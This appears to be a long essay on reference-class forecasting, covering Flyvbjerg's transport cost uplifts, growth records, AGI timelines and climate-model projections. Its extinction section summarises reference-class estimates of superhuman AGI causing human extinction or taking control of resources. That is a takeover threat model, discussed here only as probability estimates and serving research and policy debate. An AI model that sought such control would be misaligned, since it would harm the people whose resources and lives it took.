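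Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every informative account of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. If a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, someone must decide which features belong to the set-up. If it comes from dividing the possibilities into equally likely ones, someone must decide how to divide them. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem only by accepting any internally consistent set of beliefs. On that view 10% and 90% are equally good answers for John Smith, and it is unclear why his doctor should act on either.

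Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional on something. John Smith then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that the doctor still has to choose which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part with credences is finding the objective considerations that should constrain them. So a forecaster who says that "30% by 2035" is only a credence still has to explain why it should be 30%.

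Tetlock's three classes for a Greek exit from the euro involve the same trade-off. Many negotiations have failed, but most have little in common with a country leaving a currency union, while forced currency conversions are much more similar but rarer. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Tetlock thinks forecasters can place even the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring in reference classes. Greece kept the euro, but that doesn't show which class was best, because any class with a rate below 50% would have made that the more likely outcome.

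### Where the method works

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately estimated how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and no school ever used the book.

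The expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he hadn't connected it with what he knew about other teams. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute such errors to a strong tendency to see each problem as unique. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case "surely a fluke" and doesn't treat the story as proof that the method works. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which can be enough to show that a plan is hopeless.

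Transport projects provide much better evidence. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a method he developed for the British government. The planner chooses a class of completed projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The planner then works out how far those projects exceeded their budgets and adds a corresponding percentage, called an uplift, to the new project's budget. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

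| Project type | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

The figures for roads come from 172 completed projects, of which 80% exceeded their budgets by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget on a £100 million motorway should therefore ask for £132 million. The planner doesn't need to predict what will go wrong, such as bad weather, a bankrupt contractor or unexpected rock.

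The first practical use was in October 2004, for Line 2 of a planned tram system in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts instead. They estimated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

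Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the tram project's overrun at 52% in real terms, which lies between the two uplifts for rail. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, since it is one project and the 2004 calculation covered only one of its lines. The promoter's team had claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within its funding, when data already available suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. Planners have since used the method on many other projects, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) names London's £16 billion Crossrail line as the most expensive of them.

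Transport suits the method for reasons that don't apply everywhere. There are many completed projects, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30. The outcome is a sum of money that auditors can check. The process that produces overruns is also stable. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts hadn't become more accurate in 70 years, despite better data and models, so old projects remain a good guide to new ones. If planners had learned from their mistakes, uplifts calculated from their earlier projects would now be too high.

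A transport ministry also makes many forecasts at once. Flyvbjerg recommends the smaller uplift to an investor with a large portfolio, because savings on one project can pay for overruns on another. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that the reference class problem is easier to manage when statistical and machine-learning tools predict many individual probabilities at once, although the problem of the single case remains unsolved. The ministry can find out after fifty roads whether it chose a good class, but nobody can run that check for a single event such as the arrival of AGI.

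Flyvbjerg recognizes that choosing a reference class is harder when a technology is new and unfamiliar. His own guidance partly illustrates this, because for IT projects he had no distribution of outcomes, only an earlier review's range of uplifts, from 10% to 200%. Forecasting AGI also differs in kind, because his method corrects an existing budget for something engineers know how to build. No comparable plan exists for AGI, so a forecaster can't simply take the developers' date and add the usual delay.

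### Growth and diffusion

People who define transformative AI by its economic effects can choose between two long records of growth that support opposite forecasts. In the United States and other leading economies, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Electric power, antibiotics, cars, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, but none permanently raised the growth rate. If AI is like these technologies, it may sustain 2% growth for another few decades. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The leading economies have not come close to 30% growth in any year on record.

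Over several thousand years, though, growth has accelerated enormously. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. In the model, a larger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, the economy completes infinitely many doublings within 200 years. The fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and treats the result as a sign that very rapid change is possible and that the model must break down at some point. The estimates for early periods are very rough, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts.

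Davidson explains how one mechanism could have produced both records. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas and so produced more output. Growth accelerated while this loop operated. In the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer added inventors at the same rate, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI could do the work of researchers, companies could turn extra output into more research by buying computers, and growth might accelerate again.

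If this explanation is right, the choice of class depends on whether AI can replace human researchers. Neither growth record shows whether it can, because people did all the research in both. A forecaster therefore has to form a view about AI before choosing which record to extrapolate. This means the outside view depends here on an inside view and doesn't make such judgments unnecessary.

Another reference class is the spread of earlier technologies. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) explains why electricity took so long to raise productivity in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine driving every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which often meant waiting until the old factory wore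 out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with its effects limited by how quickly people and institutions can reorganize.

This class has only a few members, such as steam power, electricity and computers, and is relevant only as far as AI needs a comparable reorganization. A chatbot that answers a lawyer's question needs hardly any, but a hospital that wants AI to run its wards may need new staff roles, liability rules and records. An AI that could plan and carry out the reorganization itself would resemble the electric motor much less, and people who expect fast effects usually have such an AI in mind.

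A simple base rate also suggests that AGI by 2030 is unlikely. Davidson's formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and assuming no AGI by the end of 2026, gives about a 1% chance of AGI from 2027 through 2030. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament also gave 1% by 2030. These estimates are about when someone will build AGI, while the growth and diffusion classes are about what happens to the economy. The classes contradict one another less than they first seem to, because AGI could arrive in 2029 while growth stayed near 2% for another fifteen years.

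### Extinction from AGI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff, is the most extensive attempt to apply many reference classes to one question. It looks for classes that could suggest how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction, rather than when AGI will arrive. Depending on how Freitas-Groff combined and interpreted the classes, the probability by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table gives his fifty-year figures for five of them.

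| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Other species that went extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions, of which there are none | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as those that lead to recalls | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems to date | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
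| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

The average for the class of more intelligent species is over a thousand times the average for known threats. The species class includes large mammals that disappeared soon after humans reached their habitats, and island birds that died out after new mammals arrived. Arguments about the danger of superhuman AGI often use this analogy, Freitas-Groff notes, and most of them are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. But the causes of biological extinction may have little to do with AGI. The estimates for asteroids and supernovae are firmer, but an asteroid has no goals and cannot respond to attempts to deflect it.

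For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. If there have been n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). With 81 inventions this gives 0.6%. Grouping the same inventions into seven categories gives about 6%, even though the history is the same. Davidson faced the same difficulty in choosing between month-long and year-long trials. Inventions that once looked threatening are especially hard to count because there is no agreed list of them, and Freitas-Groff calls his own definition subjective.

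The averaging method also matters. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.01% is about 25%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.7%. For the species class, Freitas-Groff's geometric mean is 0.524%, less than a tenth of the ordinary average. His geometric mean for AI systems to date, 0.139%, must contain an error because it exceeds the highest estimate in the class. He calls the whole exercise rough and says he sometimes plays "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model.

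Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of exercise. They argue that the classes people have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, give no information about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their objection is convincing against anyone who presents 4% as a measurement. It is less convincing against using the numbers to identify what two people disagree about, even if that doesn't settle who is right. For example, Freitas-Groff concludes that most of his classes don't support a greater than even chance of extinction, and that people should worry more the more they think AGI resembles the arrival of humans among other animals.

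He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans would be controlled by superhuman AGI. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, well above those for extinction. He based them partly on the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and corporations hold. AGI could control resources on people's behalf, so a high estimate doesn't necessarily imply a catastrophe.

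### "Reference class tennis"

Critics call it reference class tennis when one person cites the industrial revolution, another replies with cold fusion, and a third brings up the extinction of the mammoth. They suspect that each person chose a conclusion first and then looked for a class to support it.

The dispute goes back to at least October 2005, when Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) argued in a mailing-list thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed cases that were close to independent draws from one distribution, like rolls of a die, and that people tended to pick analogies after deciding what the result should be. He concluded that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "screwed". Robin Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that useful comparisons don't need such strict conditions. He suggested a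 class for Yudkowsky's own claim: past predictions of events that the forecaster described as unlike anything before. That class would include many failed prophecies but also the atomic bomb, and someone would have to compile it to find out what rate it gives.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected to people who invoke the outside view to end an argument, when only something like a series of replicated experiments would justify that. The discussion of that post includes an accusation that people make "a selective search for a reference class". For example, if contacts between societies have become more peaceful as technology has advanced, one could extrapolate the trend and expect extremely peaceful aliens. Someone who accepts this kind of extrapolation for AI but rejects it for aliens needs a reason from outside the reference class.

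Yudkowsky also proposed a less strict test than requiring independent draws. A class supports a forecast if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. Otherwise, the comparison is only an analogy. A new road passes when compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads. AGI probably fails when compared with asteroids, but it may pass when compared with Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, which is so varied that almost any ambitious technology would pass. But the average of a varied class may be a poor guide to any particular member.

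Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, criticizes the term "outside view". He once encouraged people to use it more, but came to think that its meaning had expanded too far. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing a claim because it sounded strange. He had also heard the same model of AI timelines described as both an outside view and an inside view. The experiments that support the outside view tested something much narrower, the use of statistics from closely similar cases. He thinks people wrongly extend that method's good reputation to these other habits, so he asks them to name the method they are using.

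One critic replied to Kokotajlo that most items on his list do share a reliance on regularities instead of an explanation of how the thing works. The critic thought it would be enough to replace "the outside view" with "an outside view", which makes it obvious that there are others. This wouldn't fully answer Kokotajlo, since there is far less data behind a regularity such as "strange claims are usually false" than there is on the cost of roads. Still, the two proposals lead to much the same practice, because a person who must say "my outside view is the record of eleven successful technologies" has told everyone what to question.

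In another defense of the method, Freitas-Groff accepts that people can always find another class, but thinks that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is informative. He wants a class to be a starting point for discussion. Tetlock's tournaments give this view some empirical support. Questions about wars and elections also fit many classes, and forecasters must use judgment to choose among them, yet the best forecasters still perform well. So the freedom to choose doesn't make the method useless in geopolitics. That freedom may be a bigger problem for AGI forecasts, because forecasters in tournaments learn from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

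Stating the weights makes the disagreement easier to examine. Suppose two people use only the table's averages for a more intelligent species and for known extinction threats. One gives the species class a weight of 50% and gets 3.3%, while the other gives it 5% and gets 0.34%. The average for known threats is too small to affect either result much, so their disagreement is about how closely AGI resembles a new species.

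### When the rate itself changes

A reference class can meet every reasonable standard and still fail if the process behind it changes. Mathematical conjectures looked like a good class in 2021 because there were many of them and it was easy to tell when one had been settled. The yearly rate of 1 in 170 that Davidson took from AI Impacts therefore rested on better data than the figures for his other classes.

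Those data described what human mathematicians could do, so they could not have shown when machines would begin to produce such proofs. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

An invented example shows how slowly a base rate adjusts to a change like this. Suppose someone has followed 100 open conjectures for 60 years, replacing each one that is resolved. At a rate of 1 in 170 per year, about 35 are resolved in that time. Then AI raises the rate tenfold, and about six are resolved in a single year. Adding that year to the record gives 41 successes in 6,100 conjecture-years, or about 1 in 149. The true rate is now 1 in 17, but the new estimate is far from it because the 60 years of data that made the original estimate reliable now outweigh the one year of new data.

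The opposite mistake would be to discard the old rate and announce a new one after a few months. Companies publish the problems their models solve and say less about the ones their models fail to solve. The first conjectures solved may also be the ones best suited to AI. Counting is difficult too, because one proof can settle several conjectures. Measuring the new rate would require choosing a list of open conjectures in advance and tracking all of them.

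Transport could change in the same way. If AI designed and managed large projects, seventy years of overruns by human planners might become a poor guide to the next railway. But a ministry would notice within a decade, because projects would finish well under their adjusted budgets. Forecasters using a base rate for AGI would get no such warning, because every year before AGI arrives, including the last, looks like another failure.

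### What gives a class weight

The table compares the main classes by the features that make the method work for transport.

| Class | Cases | Outcome | Process behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects | 172 for roads, 63 for light rail | Cost overrun, measured | Stable for 70 years |
| Growth in leading economies | 150 years of largely shared history | Output, well measured | Stable while humans did the research |
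| World growth since 10,000 BC | One history | Output, roughly estimated for most of it | Changed when birth rates fell |
| Spread of major technologies | A handful | Productivity, measured for some | Depends on how much firms must reorganize |
| Mathematical conjectures | Many | Clear once a proof exists | Rate measured on human mathematicians only |
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | One arrival, many affected species | Extinctions, some known only from fossils | Biological, perhaps unlike AGI |

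The number of past cases matters less than whether the same causes are at work in the new one. A planner could learn a good deal from ten closely similar projects, but thousands of years of economic growth under human researchers may be a poor guide if machines take over the research. A forecaster should therefore explain what caused the past outcomes and why those causes will still operate. This requires some knowledge of the case itself, so forecasters can use the outside view to check their reasoning about AI but not to replace it.

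Forecasters should also choose the class before they calculate the answer. Someone who lists technologies, including the failures, before calculating a rate has less opportunity to steer the result than someone who argues from a few vivid examples. With enough cases, they can also hide some of the outcomes and check whether the rest of the class predicts them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that planners nearly always believe their own project is better managed than average, and that adjusting the forecast for this belief without objective evidence restores the bias that the class removed. Likewise, a forecaster who moves from a 1% base rate for AGI to 50% needs evidence that would persuade someone who had started with a different class.

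For AGI, it would also help to write down in advance what would make a reference class obsolete. Users of the 1 in 170 figure could have agreed in 2021 to stop relying on it once a machine proved a notable conjecture without human help. Users of the 2% growth record could set a similar condition now, such as AI doing most of the research in a large industry.

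## Why can climate scientists attach numbers to the future, and how far does the contrast with AI hold?

Climate scientists, like AGI forecasters, predict something without a close precedent, though critics who call AGI forecasts speculation often hold up climate science as the better example. In 2019 the air held more carbon dioxide (CO2) than at any time in at least two million years, according to *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A base rate taken from recent centuries would therefore mislead, as the old rate for mathematical conjectures did once AI began to prove them. Physics lets climate scientists calculate what happens at concentrations nobody has measured before, but they have no comparable way to calculate how much CO2 people will choose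 to emit.

### Records, physics and models

Thermometer readings have covered enough of the world to give a global average since 1850. The decade from 2011 to 2020 was 1.09°C warmer than the second half of the nineteenth century, give or take a little over 0.1°C. For earlier periods scientists use indirect evidence. Bubbles in polar ice preserve samples of air from the past 800,000 years, and tree rings, corals and sediments carry traces of past temperatures. The last period that may have been as warm as 2011 to 2020 was about 125,000 years ago, but slow changes in Earth's orbit caused that warmth over thousands of years.

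CO2 absorbs some of the heat that Earth would otherwise radiate into space. The resulting change in the planet's energy balance is called radiative forcing, and doubling the CO2 in the air produces about 3.7 watts of it per square meter. If nothing else changed, the surface would have to warm by roughly 1.2°C to radiate that energy away. But warmer air holds more water vapor, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, and their effect is the hardest to calculate. With these feedbacks, the best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling, called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, is 3°C.

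A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how energy, air and water move between them. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas, which they adjust until the model resembles the real climate. This tuning weakens the most common test of a model, the hindcast, in which it must reproduce past temperatures from known causes. A model may match twentieth-century temperatures partly because modelers adjusted it to do so. Hindcasts still help identify causes, because simulations with only the sun and volcanoes don't produce the observed warming until modelers add human influences.

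Many groups build competing climate models. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, includes 37 from the latest generation. Some research centers submit several versions of one model, so the 37 are not all independent. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore group models into families and give each family equal weight.

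### How seventeen old projections turned out

Nobody can tune a model to temperatures that haven't happened yet, so old projections are a harder test than hindcasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures, from each projection's publication until 2017 or its end date, whichever came first. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

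A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, the researchers compared how much warming each projection implied per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projects 1°C of warming from an extra 1.85 watts per square meter of forcing, equivalent to 2°C for a doubling of CO2 (3.7 × 1/1.85). If people then add only 1.3 watts and the world warms by 0.7°C, the projection is over 40% too high. But the real climate has also warmed by the equivalent of 2°C per doubling (3.7 × 0.7/1.3), so the physics is right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

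The best-known case is a 1988 projection by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. Their middle scenario, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. After correcting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27), the model was about 21% too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty. According to RealClimate, the same scenario projected warming of 0.29°C per decade from 1984 to 2025, while actual warming was 0.23°C per decade.

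Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection for skill, and the average was 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than a forecast of no change. Warming was harder to forecast in the early 1970s than it may look now, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Someone who extrapolated that trend would have forecast further cooling. The early modelers had little evidence of warming and relied on physics, and they did better than the outside view would have.

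Some projections came out right partly by luck. One from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Like several others of that decade, it ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every influence except CO2, which made its forcing too low, and the two errors roughly canceled. The 17 projections are also not fully independent, since Hansen and his colleagues supplied five of them. A projection with wide uncertainty is also more likely to be consistent with observations than a precise one.

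### Narrowing climate sensitivity

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, in 2013, put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C and gave no best estimate. Allan and colleagues report a likely range (at least 66% probability) of 2.5 to 4°C in the Sixth, half as wide, and a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2 to 5°C.

This improvement came from combining four kinds of evidence:

- the physics of individual processes, such as how clouds respond to warming
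- temperatures and other measurements since the nineteenth century
- past climates, such as ice ages
- relationships across models between something observable today and the model's sensitivity

Combining methods helps because independent errors partly cancel. If four independent methods each gave an estimate of 3°C with a standard error of 1°C, their average would have a standard error of only 0.5°C. An error shared by all the methods would not cancel, however many were added. Ice-age evidence is therefore valuable because its errors probably have little to do with errors in modern thermometers or cloud formulas.

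The IPCC used the combined evidence to adjust its temperature projections rather than simply averaging the models. Several of the latest models have a sensitivity above 5°C and would have pulled the average up. Zeke Hausfather, who led the study of old projections, explains the problem of these "hot models" in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (December 2025). The newest generation as a whole warms about a quarter faster than the real world has since 1970. Models from around 2004 match the trend since 1970 almost exactly, but much of that match is a hindcast, and they underestimate the warming since the early 2000s.

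Recent measurements have reopened the question of whether the range is too low. The world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the 15 years to 2025, twice the typical rate since 1970. Hausfather thinks natural variation explains part of this and that it is too early to say how much. Earth's energy imbalance, the energy it absorbs minus the energy it radiates, averaged 0.79 watts per square meter in 2006–2018 and 1.12 in 2013–2025, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. Eos, an Earth science magazine, describes a 2025 analysis in which the imbalance was almost double what models had predicted.

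Gyuleva and colleagues think one of the earlier lines of evidence was biased. Models that warm more in recent decades also tend to warm more in the future, so researchers had used the observed warming to rule out the most sensitive models. But the eastern Pacific cooled, while most models simulated warming there, and this may have temporarily held down global temperatures. Gyuleva's team corrected for natural variation and added satellite data on the energy imbalance. They estimated how much the planet would have warmed by the time CO2 doubles if it rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. This is a shorter-term measure than equilibrium sensitivity. Their range is 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with 1.2 to 2.4°C in earlier work.

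The midpoint of the new range is a quarter higher than that of the old one. That is a serious revision for coastal planners, but it is small compared with the disagreement about AGI, where informed people differ by decades. Climate models do much worse on some regional questions. *Confronting climate models with observations* describes a study in Science Advances which found that they often misrepresent long-term changes in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. So the old projections succeeded on one quantity, the global average, and that success doesn't automatically extend even to other parts of climate science.

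### A thousand billion tonnes

Each additional 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Allan and colleagues describe the relationship as nearly linear, so multiplication is enough for a rough estimate of warming.

Between 1850 and 2019 people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2. At 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, that gives 1.08°C of warming, with a range of 0.65 to 1.51°C. The IPCC's best estimate of human-caused warming by the 2010s is 1.07°C. Scientists used historical data to estimate the 0.45°C, so this close match isn't an independent test. The 1.07°C also includes warming from methane and other gases, and cooling from air pollution, which partly offset each other.

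If people emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly the rate around 2020, for 25 years, the total of 1,000 billion tonnes will add 0.45°C of warming (range 0.27 to 0.63°C). If they instead cut emissions in a straight line to zero over the same 25 years, they will emit 500 billion tonnes and add about 0.23°C (range 0.14 to 0.32°C).

The same relationship can be used in reverse to calculate a carbon budget. At the beginning of 2020, the world had about 0.43°C to go before reaching 1.5°C of warming. Dividing that by the warming per tonne of CO2 suggests that people could emit another 956 billion tonnes. The IPCC's budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 500 billion, because it also allows for other greenhouse gases and for effects such as thawing permafrost. The budget falls to 300 billion for an 83% chance.

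Climate projections estimate the probability of different temperatures if people emit a certain amount, but not the probability that people will emit that amount. An AGI forecast such as "30% by 2035" is unconditional, so the person who gives it has to account for how much companies will spend, whether governments will intervene and whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips.

### The dispute over scenario probabilities

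The IPCC's projections for the end of the century use five scenarios. The table gives the warming for 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900.

| Scenario | CO2 emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Fall to net zero around 2050 | 1.4°C | 1.0 to 1.8°C |
| Low | Fall to net zero after 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.3 to 2.4°C |
| Intermediate | Stay near current levels until mid-century | 2.7°C | 2.1 to 3.5°C |
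| High | Roughly double by 2100 | 3.6°C | 2.8 to 4.6°C |
| Very high | Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4°C | 3.3 to 5.7°C |

The very likely range of warming within the intermediate scenario is 1.4°C wide, while the best estimates for the lowest and highest emissions scenarios are 3°C apart. Predicting how warm the 2080s will be therefore depends at least as much on forecasting emissions as on physics. Allan and colleagues state that they did not assess how likely or feasible the scenarios are.

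In 2001 the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100 without indicating which part of that range was more probable. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to this omission in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that people deciding how to respond need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that if the experts who built the scenarios refuse to estimate this, people who know less will.

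Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped build those scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often governments tax carbon or solar panels become cheap. They worried that invented probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind expert opinion.

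Their objection is much like the one critics make against AGI forecasts. It is correct about where the numbers would come from, but a decision still requires some weighting. Suppose one planner gives the five scenarios equal weight and another gives the highest only 2%. Going by best estimates alone, only the highest scenario exceeds 4°C of warming, so the first planner puts the chance of that at 20% and the second at 2%, although they agree on all the physics. A planner who refuses to assign weights and builds a sea wall for the intermediate scenario has still acted as if the higher ones were unlikely enough to ignore.

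Later events partly supported Schneider. Many researchers studied the effects of RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario and the predecessor of the highest one in the table, and called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that the scenario would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They asked scenario developers to indicate which pathways are more likely. But in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, published the same year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues found that the scenario had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century.

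Both sides could be right, because a pathway can fit the first fifteen years and become implausible later. When Gyuleva and colleagues needed a scenario to extend their simulations from 2015 to 2024, they chose the intermediate one as the closest to what had happened. The episode suggests that readers can still assume a probability when none is given, as many did when they treated the extreme scenario as the expected one.

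Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI forecasters borrow climate science's conditional approach and ask how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different policies. This would separate disagreements about how much will be spent from disagreements about what the spending achieves. However, a conditional forecast is only as reliable as the estimate of how the condition affects the result. Climate scientists can estimate 0.45°C of warming for each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much closer each trillion dollars of investment brings AGI.

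### Where climate scientists use judgment

Warming rises roughly in proportion to emissions, but other changes in the climate may not. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganizes, often abruptly or irreversibly, as when an ice sheet collapses or a large forest dies. Allan and colleagues write that such outcomes "cannot be ruled out" and give no probability for most of them. They have only medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation, which carries heat northwards, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. In the highest-emissions scenario, sea level is likely to rise by 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100, but they can't exclude a rise approaching two meters because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

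Where models are inadequate, researchers have asked experts. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five possible events, including the melting of Greenland's ice and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The scientists gave ranges of probability, many of them wide, instead of single numbers. The researchers calculated from these ranges that the chance of triggering at least one event was at least 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level, and at least 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C.

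These numbers are credences, like those in a survey about AGI, but they have somewhat better support because the experts could draw on the physics of ice and on evidence that ice sheets melted in earlier warm periods. Still, no one had observed human emissions pushing any of these systems over a threshold, and the experts' forecasts on such questions had never been scored. A critic who rejects every probability without a base rate would have to reject these numbers and much of what governments know about the worst climate risks.

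Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith argue in *Escape from model-land* (2019) that even a detailed model can give a misleading probability. Model-land is their name for the imaginary world in which the model is perfect. If 90 of 100 simulations stay below 3°C of warming, the probability of that outcome in model-land is 90%. The real probability may be quite different, because all the simulations could leave out the same process. More computing power makes the number more precise without making it more accurate.

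Thompson and Smith describe two ways to turn a model's output into a forecast about the real world. The first is to compare the model's forecasts with later events often enough to learn how large its errors are, which works for tomorrow's weather but not for the year 2100. The second is to have experts judge how far to trust the model. The IPCC did this in 2013 with the range that contained 90% of simulated temperatures for the end of the century. It called that range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, to allow for things the models might have missed. The size of that reduction was a matter of judgment and could not have been calculated.

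AGI forecasters can also adjust a model's output, and some do, but they have less evidence to guide them. A climate scientist who widens a range can check how far past projections missed, but someone who lowers a model's 50% chance of AGI by 2030 to 30% has no past cases of AGI arriving with which to judge the size of the adjustment.

### Green hydrogen and captured carbon

Climate projections also depend on technology, which is as hard to forecast in climate science as anywhere else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the same 2022 tournament that covered AGI. The tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and subject-matter experts. Two of the questions concerned technologies for cutting or removing emissions.

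| Outcome in 2024 | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO2 captured directly from the air, per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts expected. Looking only two years ahead, the experts made a forecast for carbon capture that was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters made one that was 32 times too high. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI, so they weren't simply too optimistic about technology.

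Two questions are too few to establish how well people forecast clean energy in general, but they show that a question isn't easier to answer just because it concerns the climate. Like progress in AI, the amount of carbon that machines capture depends on subsidies, investors and engineering, and the laws of radiation don't help predict any of these. The IPCC's two lowest scenarios also assume that people will eventually remove more CO2 than they emit. Planting trees and other methods could contribute, but the assumption is about future technology and policy, and it affects the temperature at the end of the table's first two rows.

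### The two fields side by side

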